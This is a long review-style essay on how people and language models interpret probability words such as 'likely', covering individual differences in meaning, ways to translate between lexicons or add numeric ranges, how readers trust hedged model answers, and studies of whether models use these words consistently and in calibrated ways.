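People differ from one another on "likely" by more than a typical model differs from the average person. Petridis and colleagues found that models give most words higher numbers than people do, by about 5 points for "likely" and "unlikely". In Kucharski's quiz, people's numbers for "likely" had a standard deviation of about 10 points. If those numbers follow a bell curve, a model 5 points above the mean is on average about 9 points away from a user. A model that matched the mean would still be about 8 points away on average, so closing the average gap would help most users little.

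### Stable within a person, different between people

Asking the same people twice gives better evidence than a one-off quiz, where some of the spread in answers comes from slips and guesses. Budescu and Wallsten describe three studies that did this, with army personnel, psychology graduate students and faculty, and children aged 9 to 15. In all three, answers varied far more between people than within one person. People also rank the words differently, so differences in how they use a number scale can't explain all of the variation.

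Professional experience can narrow the differences. Doctors agreed with each other about the numbers more than parents of young children did. People also agree more on words for probabilities near 0%, 50% and 100% than on words for those in between, such as "likely" and "unlikely".

People's curves also differ in shape, so some readers think "unlikely" fits a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred, while others would expect something like "very unlikely".

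A word can have a stable meaning for one person and still cover a wide range of probabilities. When 20 people described 11 spinners six times each, they used the same phrase for a range of chances. In about half the cases, the variance within one person exceeded the variance between people. A researcher who knows a user's curve for "likely" therefore knows where the word is centred, but not which probability the user has in mind on a given occasion.

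A group of political forecasters put numbers on 14 probability words, first in isolation and then in paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. They disagreed more about most of the words when they read them in the paragraphs. This may be because the paragraphs contained other vague terms, such as "hostile activities", or because the forecasters mixed in their own views of the events.

People tend not to notice any of this. According to the literature review *Verbal uncertainty expressions*, they severely underestimate how much the meanings vary.

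### Different words altogether

People's lexicons also differ in which words they contain. Budescu and Wallsten give several examples:

- The 20 people in the spinner experiment came up with 111 different phrases for the 11 chances.
- In another study, 40 forecasters used 148 phrases for 11 probabilities of drawing a ball of a certain colour.
- In a third, 21 people each built a vocabulary from "certain", "toss-up", "impossible" and eight phrases of their choice from a list of 64. They selected 60 distinct phrases between them. Only 8 of these appealed to more than five people, and 20 had a single taker each.

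These counts cover the words people write, and most readers understand many more, including words like "doubtful" that they may never write themselves. The differences matter more when a model draws distinctions that the reader doesn't. A model might use "probable", "likely" and "quite likely" for three levels of confidence, and a user who treats them as synonyms would miss the differences.

### Translating between two lexicons

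Kent wanted everyone to adopt the same meanings. Budescu and Karelitz (2003), in *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, instead let people keep their own and translate between them:

1. The speaker and the listener each list the phrases they normally use, enough to cover the whole scale from 0 to 1. In the experiments this took 5 to 11 phrases.
2. Both give direct ratings for their own phrases, which produce a membership function for each phrase.
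3. When the speaker uses a phrase, a program replaces it with the listener's phrase whose curve is closest.

"Closest" can mean several things, and Budescu and Karelitz use two measures. One is the total area between the two curves, and the other is the distance between their peaks:

area distance = ∫ |μ_speaker(p) − μ_listener(p)| dp, for p from 0 to 1

peak distance = |peak of speaker's curve − peak of listener's curve|

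Both are zero for identical curves.

Take an invented model whose "likely" peaks at 0.80, and two users. To keep the sums simple, let every curve be a triangle that has a height of 1 at its peak and reaches zero 0.15 to either side. The distances from the model's "likely" are then:

| User's phrase | Peak | Peak distance | Area distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user's "likely" | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
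| First user's "very likely" | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.039 |
| Second user's "likely" | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.039 |

The first user takes the model's "likely" to mean 65%, which is 15 points too low, so they need a translation. If the program shows them "very likely" instead, they are only 2 points off. The second user is already within 2 points and can read the original word.

The same fix would not work for every user. Suppose the developer made the model write "very likely" wherever it now writes "likely". The first user would benefit, but the second user's "very likely" might peak at 0.90, which would make their reading 10 percentage points too high.

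The two measures can also lead to different words. Suppose the first user sometimes writes "about four in five", with a narrow curve that peaks at 0.80 and reaches zero at 0.75 and 0.85. Its peak distance from the model's "likely" is 0, so it is a closer match than "very likely" by that measure, but its area distance is 0.10, which makes "very likely" the closer match by area. The area measure seems better here, because "about four in five" would make the model sound more precise than it was.

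### How much translation helps

Budescu and Karelitz report on four experiments with 128 students in total. Each student looked at a series of partly shaded targets and judged the chance that a dart aimed at the centre would land in the shaded part. They answered in their own phrases on some occasions and in numbers on others. The researchers then paired the students up and counted how often both gave the same answer for the same target:

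| Experiment | Own phrases | Translated by area | Translated by peak | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| 2 | 4% | 22% | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| 4 (across languages) | 6% | 34% | 35% | 40% |

The fourth experiment included native speakers of French, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish, and the first column for that experiment uses their own translations into English. Across the four experiments, translation cut disagreement from around 95% to between 65% and 81%. A later paper, *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"* (Karelitz and Budescu, 2004), reports a significant reduction in errors in all three of its studies.

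The figures for untranslated phrases overstate the original problem. If one student writes "probable" and another writes "likely", they are counted as disagreeing even if both words mean 70% to both students. Part of the improvement therefore comes from swapping synonyms. The count is also strict for numbers, because the students had 21 to choose from and a difference of 5 points counted as a miss.

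For 113 of the students, the researchers compared each phrase's peak with the average number the same student gave to the targets they had described with that phrase. The median absolute difference was about 10 points, with almost no overall lean up or down, so people are typically off by that much even when they translate their own words into numbers. By that standard, the first user's 15-point gap is worth correcting and the second user's 2-point gap is not.

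The peak measure did nearly as well as the area measure in these experiments, which makes the method more practical to use with a chatbot. Rating eight phrases at eleven probabilities takes 88 judgments, and few users would complete them all. Giving the best number for each phrase takes only eight. An even simpler method would match phrases by rank, so that the second-strongest of a model's seven phrases becomes the second-strongest of the user's seven. This requires no numbers, but it assumes that both sets of phrases divide the scale in a similar way.

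Translation can't settle a difference of opinion. Budescu and Karelitz give the example of anti-smoking activists and tobacco lobbyists who read the same new study on second-hand smoke. They would probably disagree about the danger even if they used words identically. The experiments used shaded targets, so everyone saw the same evidence, and they didn't test whether people made better decisions after a translation. When one side is a model, translation also requires the model to use "likely" in line with its measured curve.

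### Numbers in brackets

Putting the intended numbers next to the words is simpler, because nobody has to measure what the words mean to each reader. Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 volunteers, just over half of them in Australia. They read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely continue to deteriorate". After each sentence, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors meant.

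American intelligence agencies have official ranges for probability phrases, for example 55% to 80% for "likely". In one experiment with these phrases, one group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the table of ranges, and a third could hover over a phrase to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The researchers scored each answer by how far the participant's range overlapped with the official one. They divided the width that the two ranges share by the total width they span. If someone thinks that "very unlikely" means 1% to 15%, their range shares 10 points with the official one and the two together span 19, which gives an overlap of 53%. The averages were:

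| What participants saw | Overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hover text did little because fewer than half of the participants in those groups looked at the ranges even once. Among those who did, the overlap was 44% with the link and 49% with the hover text. Even these participants often skipped the ranges, and those who used the link clicked on it for an average of only two of the eight sentences.

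The overlap score is strict, which helps explain why it was only 66% for people who had the answer in front of them. Someone who says that "likely" means 60% to 75% scores only 60%, even though that range is entirely inside the official one. The share of best estimates outside the official range is easier to interpret, and the brackets reduced it from 41% to 18%. Participants who did better on a short numeracy test also tended to match the official ranges more closely.

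A chatbot might add a range in brackets, as in "likely (75–85%)", which would give both of the invented users the same numbers. Writers may object, as Kent's colleagues did, but they can get used to it. Wintle and colleagues cite a Canadian intelligence unit that added figures such as "very unlikely (1/10)" to its reports between 2004 and 2011. Its analysts resisted at first but later accepted the practice.

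Numbers don't remove every difference between people. Budescu and Karelitz compared each student's numbers for the dart targets with the true chances, and described the relationship with a single value α:

log(reported odds) = α × log(true odds)

A student with α = 1 reports the chances accurately. One with α = 0.7 pulls them towards 50%, reporting a 90% chance as 82%. Half of the students had an α between 0.55 and 0.98, about a third were almost exactly at 1, and the rest were above 1. These differences are mostly smaller than those between people's words, but someone who treats 90% as a little less than 90% will also do so when the number is in brackets.

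### What readers take a model's hedge to mean

Researchers can ask readers of a language model's text both what probability a hedge expresses and how probable they think the answer is. A user may understand "likely" as 80% but give the answer only a 60% chance of being right, because the chatbot was wrong yesterday. Translating the word or adding numbers in brackets can correct a misunderstanding, but it can't make the reader trust the model.

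In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write hedged answers at five levels of confidence. They then drew a sample of 10,000 answers, and five online workers scored each one from 0 to 100 for the confidence it expressed.

To clean the data, the researchers first identified workers who had followed the instructions, such as giving a score of 0 to every refusal to answer. They took the mean of those workers' scores at each level of confidence and discarded all scores more than one standard deviation from it. If all the workers had scored like this group, and their scores had followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the scores would have remained. Only about a quarter did (12,762 of 50,000), and 1,622 of the 10,000 answers still had the required three scores.

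Carelessness probably explains many of the discarded scores, but the filter also removes a careful reader who takes "I guess" to mean 60% when most people take it to mean 30%. It would also remove fair scores for an answer that came out more or less confident than intended. The final dataset therefore shows what readers think when they agree, but not how often they disagree. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human scores. Its predictions typically fall within about 7 points of the averages in this dataset, but an individual reader's scores could be much further away.

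*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) provides a second, smaller piece of evidence on meaning. Three raters per language sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate or strong by how certain they sounded. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they agree perfectly, was 0.45 for English, 0.44 for French, 0.38 for German, 0.37 for Japanese and 0.26 for Mandarin. Raters mostly disagreed about whether an expression was moderate or strong. They had passed a test of how well their ratings matched the researchers' own, so ordinary readers would probably agree even less.

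Researchers trying to improve models' hedges still tend to aim at an average reader. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) chooses phrases using the mean values that people gave to 35 common expressions in earlier studies.

### How far readers trust the answer

Tao and colleagues cite two experiments on trust, by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025), as evidence that how much people rely on an AI system depends on how confident it appears.

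In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers. Participants gave the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

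In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how accurate the multiple-choice answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants would have given the right one a higher probability about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

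In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence. Participants' trust rose with each step for all three models. Participants also trusted long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]." The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

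The same "somewhat sure" led to different probabilities depending on how much text followed it, which is a clear problem for inferring a word's meaning from such data. Either the explanation changed what participants took the phrase to mean or, more plausibly, they understood it the same way and found the longer answer more convincing. The longer low-confidence answers also contained extra reasons for doubt, so only the bare statements isolate the effect of the hedge.

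The researchers then simulated a model whose hedges match its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which participants had happened to see "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was medium, or "sure" when it was high. In this subset, participants' trust matched the models' accuracy better, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they did no better than before, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

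Rathi and colleagues measured people's behavior rather than their beliefs. They recruited 45 bilingual participants for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

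The participants who also read Japanese relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, even when the hedge was weak. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers treat them less as a sign of doubt. If so, the same person has a different lexicon in each language, and a translator between a model and a user would need curves for both languages. But the experiment didn't measure what probability participants thought a hedge expressed, so they may have read the same doubt into the Japanese wording and been more willing to rely on the model despite it.

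## Does a model use a probability word consistently?

People attach different numbers to the same probability word in different contexts. They take it to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Some of these shifts are sensible, so a model whose numbers change with the context isn't necessarily using the word badly. It is more worrying if the numbers change because of something irrelevant to what the speaker meant, or if they change when nothing else has.

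### How context changes people's readings

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox describe two experiments in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986). In the first, weather forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% for a sprained ankle and 18% for a dangerous reaction to a flu shot. In the second, students judged matched forecasts that differed only in how common the event was. The more common the event, the higher the numbers they gave for neutral words such as "possible" and stronger ones such as "usually".

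A listener can do this without changing what the word means to them. Suppose "chance" fits 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% equally well. The word gives no reason to prefer any of these, so the listener relies on what they know about the event. With invented weights, this could give:

| Event | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 40% |
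| Dangerous reaction to a flu shot | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 18% |

The averages are close to the forecasters' real ones, even though the membership function for "chance" is the same in both rows. A different number is therefore weak evidence of a different meaning. To find out whether the membership function has changed, a researcher has to measure it in both settings.

Belem and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people's readings also depend on how severe the outcome is and on what they think of the speaker. Budescu and Wallsten describe a study in which physicians gave the same phrases different numbers for the side effects of different medicines. Severe side effects are often rare, so the effects of severity and rarity are hard to separate. A listener may also suspect that the speaker is softening bad news.

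A probability phrase also points towards an event, as "some chance" does, or away from it, as "doubtful" does. Budescu and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each phrase described eleven probabilities, and to complete sentences containing the phrase. The reasons participants gave in their completions showed which way the phrase pointed. The phrase's membership function, which comes from the ratings, predicted this direction across contexts. The researchers found only limited evidence that strong modifiers make the direction more pronounced.

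A model can switch from "some chance", which emphasizes that an event might happen, to "doubtful", which emphasizes that it might not, and still mean the same probability. A consistency test that compares only numbers would miss this change in direction.

### True and false claims

When someone asks what Maria meant by "likely", the truth of her claim should have only a small effect on the answer. It can matter because some facts are widely known. Almost everyone knows that Mercury is the planet nearest the sun, so a speaker who calls this "possible" may be surer than the word suggests. People's answers can show roughly how large the effect should be.

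Belem and colleagues tested this by turning 30 easy quiz questions into 30 true statements and 30 false ones, such as "the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury" and "the nearest planet to the sun is Mars". They asked 89 people and the same ten models the same question as in their first experiment, which was how probable the speaker thought each statement was. A separate check on four of the models showed that they mostly knew the facts, correctly classifying 90% to 100% of the true statements and 83% to 97% of the false ones.

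The six models that agreed best with people gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, while the difference in people's answers was much smaller. Scores for agreement with the crowd were also lower for these statements than for claims nobody could check, by 0.9 points for people and by an average of 4.3 points for the ten models.

The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" and about 5.7 for "uncertain", and it tended to be larger for positive words such as "likely" than for negative ones such as "unlikely". Belem and colleagues don't specify whether 49.5 is an average or one model's result, but they note that ChatGPT had the largest gaps. A large gap for "possible" makes some sense, because the word fits so many probabilities that a reader has to get a number from something else, and the models seem to have used the facts even though the question was about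 the speaker.

A model's average error can hide a tendency to give higher numbers for true statements than for false ones. GPT-4 gave significantly higher numbers for true statements, yet its average error was lower on checkable claims (3.8 points) than on uncheckable ones (4.6 points). Suppose people take "likely" to mean 70%, and a model answers 75% for true statements and 65% for false ones. The two answers average 70%, but each is off by 5 points.

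The effect also appeared with 400 statements based on school science questions. Nine of the ten models gave higher numbers for the true statements, by 5.9 to 17.3 points. Raising the temperature to 1 still left gaps of 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may have smaller gaps. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models, but their prompts presented each word without a claim attached, so their results don't show whether the gaps have shrunk.

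Belem and colleagues also show how this could affect ordinary use. In June 2024 they asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two invented reports, each about scientists who believed a conclusion was "probable". For the report that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the report that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests possible link". The invented scientists were equally sure in both cases, but readers of the headlines would think they were surer about climate change. Many people would still welcome the caution about the false claim.

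### Changing the pronoun or the language

Tang and colleagues tested whether a probability word meant something different in a sentence about a woman than in one about a man. They used ten sentences about habits, such as "She probably takes the bus to work", and the same sentences with "he". Changing the pronoun made no significant difference to a model's numbers. Ten answers per version are enough to find a large difference but could easily miss a small one.

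GPT-3.5 gave different numbers in the "he" sentences than in a set of sentences without "he" or "she". The medians were 4 points apart for "almost no chance" and 5 points apart for "little chance". These differences can't be attributed to gender, because the other sentences were also about different things, such as film festivals and military airfields. Only the comparison between "he" and "she" keeps everything else the same.

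The question in these tests also allowed answers based on the model's own opinion. After a sentence such as "They will probably launch before us", the researchers asked, "with what probability do you think they will launch before us?" The wording hardly matters for an unknown launch, but one of their longer sentences was about the theory that the moon landing was a hoax. A low number there may reflect what the model has learned about the moon landing, regardless of how it interprets "likely".

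Tang and colleagues also translated 15 sentences into Chinese. For some phrases, the two GPT models' medians changed a great deal:

| Phrase | GPT-3.5, English against Chinese | GPT-4, English against Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| highly likely | 10 points | 10 points |
| very good chance | 15 points | 10 points |
| we doubt | 65 points | 40 points |

A gap of 65 points is too large to come from a slightly different sense of "doubt". The translation may explain it. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", and "we suspect it is a military airfield" suggests a high probability, while "we doubt it" suggests a low one. The result for ERNIE-4, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, fits this explanation. Its median for the Chinese phrase was 40 points away from the median for people who read "we doubt" in English.

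Models gave different answers to the same Chinese questions, which translation can't explain. For "almost certain", ERNIE-4's median was 11.5 points from GPT-3.5's and 7.5 points from GPT-4's. This may be because ERNIE-4 learned mostly from Chinese text and the GPT models mostly from English. A bilingual user therefore can't assume that a model gives a word and its translation the same probability, or that two models agree within one language.

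### Asking for an explanation

Most models gave steadier answers when Petridis and colleagues asked them to explain their numbers. For "very unlikely", every model whose answers had varied substantially became steadier. But the models also moved further apart from each other, and each tended to settle on its own number.

In a few cases the request caused errors. GPT-5.4 nano answered 90% for "impossible", and gpt-oss-20b answered 1% for "almost certain" when it mistakenly judged the text of the prompt. These answers are little evidence of what the words mean to the models, because the models had misread the task. A researcher who counted them would conclude that both terms are very vague to these models.

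The explanations themselves may not have made the other answers steadier. The prompt specified two fields, "number" and then "reason". A model that fills them in that order has already chosen its number before it writes the explanation, unless it has done some reasoning beforehand. The instruction to give a reason could still affect the number, for example by making the model treat the question more formally. Putting the reason first would better test whether thinking a word through makes its meaning more stable.

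Petridis and colleagues measured how much more each model overrated negative words such as "unlikely" than positive ones such as "likely". The models' results on the two prompts, with and without explanations, had a correlation of 0.64. Part of the gap between negative and positive words therefore comes from the model rather than the prompt.

### From a number to a word and back

The tests so far start with a word. In their round-trip test, Petridis and colleagues start with a number and check whether a model's two directions agree:

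1. Pick a whole number from 0 to 100 at random, such as 80.
2. Ask the model for a word or short phrase that best describes this probability. It might answer "very likely".
3. In a separate query, ask what probability "very likely" represents. If the model answers 88, the round-trip error is 8 points.

They drew 30 numbers and repeated each round trip five times, which gave 150 trips per model. The overall score is the mean error:

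mean error = (1 ÷ N) × sum of |starting number − returned number|

A perfect score is zero. A model that always ends up at 50, whatever the starting number, has errors that range evenly from 0 to 50 and average 25. This is a more useful baseline for a bad score than the average error of 33.3 from picking both numbers at random, because a model can reach 25 without using the starting number at all.

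A model with a small vocabulary can't reach zero even if it never contradicts itself. Suppose it only ever returns 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Each value then has to cover a range 20 points wide, and the average distance from the middle of such a range is a quarter of its width, or 5 points. In general, for a model that returns k different values:

lowest possible mean error = (100 ÷ k) ÷ 4 = 25 ÷ k

This assumes that the values are evenly spaced and that the model always uses the nearest one. The table gives results for nine of the 19 models. The last column is the number of different words a model chose for the same starting number, divided by the number of trips, so 0.2 means one word for all five trips:

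| Model | Values returned (k) | Lowest possible error | Mean error | Different words per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.79 | 7.05 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | 0.30 |
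| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 0.44 |

The larger models did much better than the small ones, including within families. The mean error was 4.63 for GPT-5, 8.98 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.77 for GPT-5.4 nano. Gemma 4 26B had an error of 7.61, about a third of the 8B version's. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6.02) did slightly better than the larger Opus 4.5, so size doesn't explain all the differences. Petridis and colleagues also note that they tested only a few models per family.

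Qwen 14B and the last three models in the table had errors above 25. They may not really have done worse than a constant answer, because the baseline of 25 is an average over all possible starting numbers. With only 30 starting numbers, it would typically vary by about 2.6 points in either direction.

The researchers also shuffled each model's returned numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times to see how often chance would give an error as low as the real one. For Mistral 7B, about one shuffle in ten did, so there is no good evidence that its returned numbers depended on the starting numbers. GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen 14B had lower errors than almost all of their shuffles, even though their errors were above 25. This is possible because returning widely spread numbers at random gives a larger error than always returning 50. But the test treats all 150 trips as unrelated, and repeated trips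 from the same number are related, so the evidence is probably weaker than it looks.

The last two columns show that GPT-5.4 nano chose its words about as consistently as several better models did, so Petridis and colleagues trace its failure to the second step, turning words into numbers. Gemma 4 8B used about three different words in five trips but still had an error below 25. Using several words needn't cause a large error if they are near-synonyms, such as "likely" and "probable".

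The lowest possible error is a less reliable measure for erratic models because it depends on how many different values a model returned, and noise alone can produce many. Gemma 4 8B returned 20 different values, which makes its lowest possible error very small, but this is little evidence that it has a rich vocabulary.

Some of the error also comes from the vagueness of the words. If a model uses "likely" for everything from 60% to 90% and always turns it back into 75%, its average error for the word is 7.5 points, even though it is completely consistent. People have this difficulty too. Budescu and Karelitz's students were typically off by about 10 points when they translated their own words. The tasks were different, but errors of 4 to 7 points don't look bad by comparison.

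A low error doesn't guarantee that other people will understand the model. If a model called an 80% chance "unlikely" and then said that "unlikely" means 80%, it would score perfectly but mislead readers. A phrase such as "about four in five" would also score well, because it restates the number without using a vague word. Since the researchers supply the probability, the test can't show whether the model uses "likely" for the same level of confidence when it describes its own answers.

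### Choosing a word for a set of data

A harder number-to-word task gives the model observations and lets it work out the probability, as Tang and colleagues did with GPT-4 and the heights of 20 specimens. The table shows the share of the 20 heights below each of five limits, and the word that the researchers counted as correct for the chance that the next specimen would be below that limit:

| Limit | Share below the limit | Correct word |
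|---|---|---|
| 99 | 60% | maybe |
| 96 | 40% | unlikely |
| 93 | 30% | unlikely |
| 89 | 10% | almost certainly not |
| 80 | 10% | almost certainly not |

They varied the topic, the spread of the data, the range in question and the list of words, which produced 360 questions. They then scored the answers in four ways:

- Opposites: if GPT-4 says "likely" for below 99, it should say "unlikely" for above 99. "Maybe" is its own opposite.
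- Order: as the limit falls from 99 to 80, the words must not get stronger. Repeating a word is allowed.
- Match: the word must be the correct one for the share.
- Order and match: from one limit to the next, the word must get weaker when the correct word does, and stay the same when the correct word does.

A model that answers "maybe" to everything would get full marks for opposites and order, but it would match only one of the five shares. On the fourth measure, it would pass two of the four steps, from 96 to 93 and from 89 to 80. GPT-4's habit of repeating one word also helped it on order, but not on the fourth measure. GPT-4 still did better than random choice on all four measures.

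Asking GPT-4 to compute the probability first improved only the match with the correct word, and only slightly. With a list of five words instead of three, GPT-4 did better on opposites, even though random choice would succeed only 20% of the time instead of 33%. It did worse on the two measures that depend on the correct word. The spread of the data made no significant difference.

The match score depends on where the researchers set the boundaries between words. They counted "maybe" as correct from 41% to 61% and "likely" from just above 61% to 92%. A model that called the 60% chance in the first row "likely" would be marked wrong, although many people would accept the word. The opposites and order scores don't depend on those boundaries, but a model can pass both with answers that convey very little.

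### The same word every time, in the wrong order

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, separate these two problems more clearly. They gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates, as if from a forecasting system. The most typical value varied between lists, from 5% to 95%, and some lists were more tightly clustered than others. The model had to describe how likely the event was with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how certain the prediction was with one of seven others, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

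The researchers placed the lists in six settings, including floods, cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations. They used ten temperatures from 0 to 0.9 and repeated every question ten times. The consistency score is the fraction of matching pairs among the ten answers. If eight answers are "likely" and two are "very likely", 29 of the 45 pairs match, so the score is 0.64.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call their second score calibration, but it has nothing to do with how often a prediction comes true. It measures whether the model's stronger words go with higher numbers. They compare the lists that received one word with those that received another. A pair counts 1 if the stronger word went with the higher typical value, 0.5 if the values were equal and 0 if the order was reversed. The average is then reduced for models that use few of the seven words:

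order score = average over pairs × log(words used) ÷ log(7)

A model that calls everything "unlikely" is perfectly consistent but has an order score of zero, because log(1) = 0. These are the results:

| Model | Likelihood: consistency | Likelihood: order | Certainty: consistency | Certainty: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
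| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

DeepSeek R1 7B nearly always chose the same likelihood word when asked the same question again, but its words were a poor guide to the underlying numbers. Qwen3 32B was less consistent, but its words were much more informative about those numbers. Repeating a question therefore isn't a good way to find out whether a model's "likely" means a higher probability than its "unlikely".

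GPT-5.4 did well on both scores for likelihood. It used one word for each typical value and moved up the list as the value rose, although the prompt never stated that value. The setting and the temperature barely affected its choices. Other models changed their words with the setting, but not in any consistent direction, and their choices didn't depend systematically on how much was at stake. For most of them, a higher temperature made the answers less consistent but slightly improved the order score, probably because they used more of the words.

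In another run, the researchers gave the models the typical value and a measure of how tightly the estimates were clustered. No model's scores improved, so the weaker models' difficulty wasn't mainly with the arithmetic. The researchers conclude that the models struggle to turn a known quantity into a word. The choice of words also matters. GPT-5.4's order score fell from 0.96 to 0.79 with a list of five likelihood words. That list came from a review of medical wording whose standard terms include "possible", according to Petridis and colleagues, and this may account for part of the drop.

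The low scores for certainty overstate the models' inconsistency. Most models kept to a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain". Under the formula, a model that uses only two of the seven phrases can't score above 0.36, even if it always puts them in the right order. The lists also gave models little reason to use the extreme phrases. For an event with a chance near 50%, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 7 points in the most scattered lists and under 2 points in the tightest. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B from 0.33 to 0.54. Both scores were still well below GPT-5.4's score for likelihood.

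Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the likelihood words with probability ranges from expert sources. GPT-5.4's choices were on average 8 points from the middle of the range, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the others. All nine models tended to choose words that were too strong for the number, although GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point.

This is the opposite of what the word-to-number results suggest. If a model takes "likely" to mean a higher probability than people do, it should use the word only for higher probabilities and so sound too cautious. The results may conflict because one study used expert ranges as its standard and the other used survey averages, and because most of the models were different. But it could equally be that these models don't choose words by the numbers they give when asked to define them.

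## When a model says "likely", how often is it right?

How often a model's "likely" answers are right depends on both the model and the questions, so there is no single percentage. Accuracy by word is the share of a model's answers with a given hedge that are right. It helps a reader decide how far to rely on an answer. Some researchers also treat it as the word's meaning in the model's answers, which is much harder to defend.

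### Seven models on seven sets of questions

Liu and colleagues measured how often answers with each hedge were correct for seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o. The seven question sets covered general knowledge, common sense, school maths, medicine, law and a mixture of academic subjects. Every question was yes-or-no or multiple choice, and the prompt told the model to add one hedge to its answer.

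When the researchers used each hedge's measured accuracy as its probability on new questions from the same set, the expected calibration error averaged 8.2%. On questions from the other sets, it averaged 17.7%. When the models gave a percentage instead of a hedge, the error was 16.6%. So a value for "fairly certain" learned from medical questions works well on other medical questions, but loses its advantage over percentages on legal ones. For GPT-4o, however, percentages had a slightly lower error (7.6%) than hedges (8.6%) even within a set.

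The order of the words also changed from set to set. The rank correlation between two sets is 1 if the words come in the same order in both, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged only 0.21, ranging from 0.11 for Mistral 7B to 0.37 for Qwen2.5 32B. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust understanding of hedges.

Small samples explain only some of the disorder. The researchers included every word with at least 10 uses. They estimated a confidence interval of about 23 points for a word with 10 uses and about 10 points for one with 50. But when they raised the minimum to 50 or 100 uses, the average correlation stayed at 0.23 and 0.21 respectively, so rare words can't be the main cause.

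Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set included a hedge whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues see this as a failure to express uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it seems. A pure guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a fifth of the time with five options, so even answers given with "I have no idea" should be right 20% to 50% of the time.

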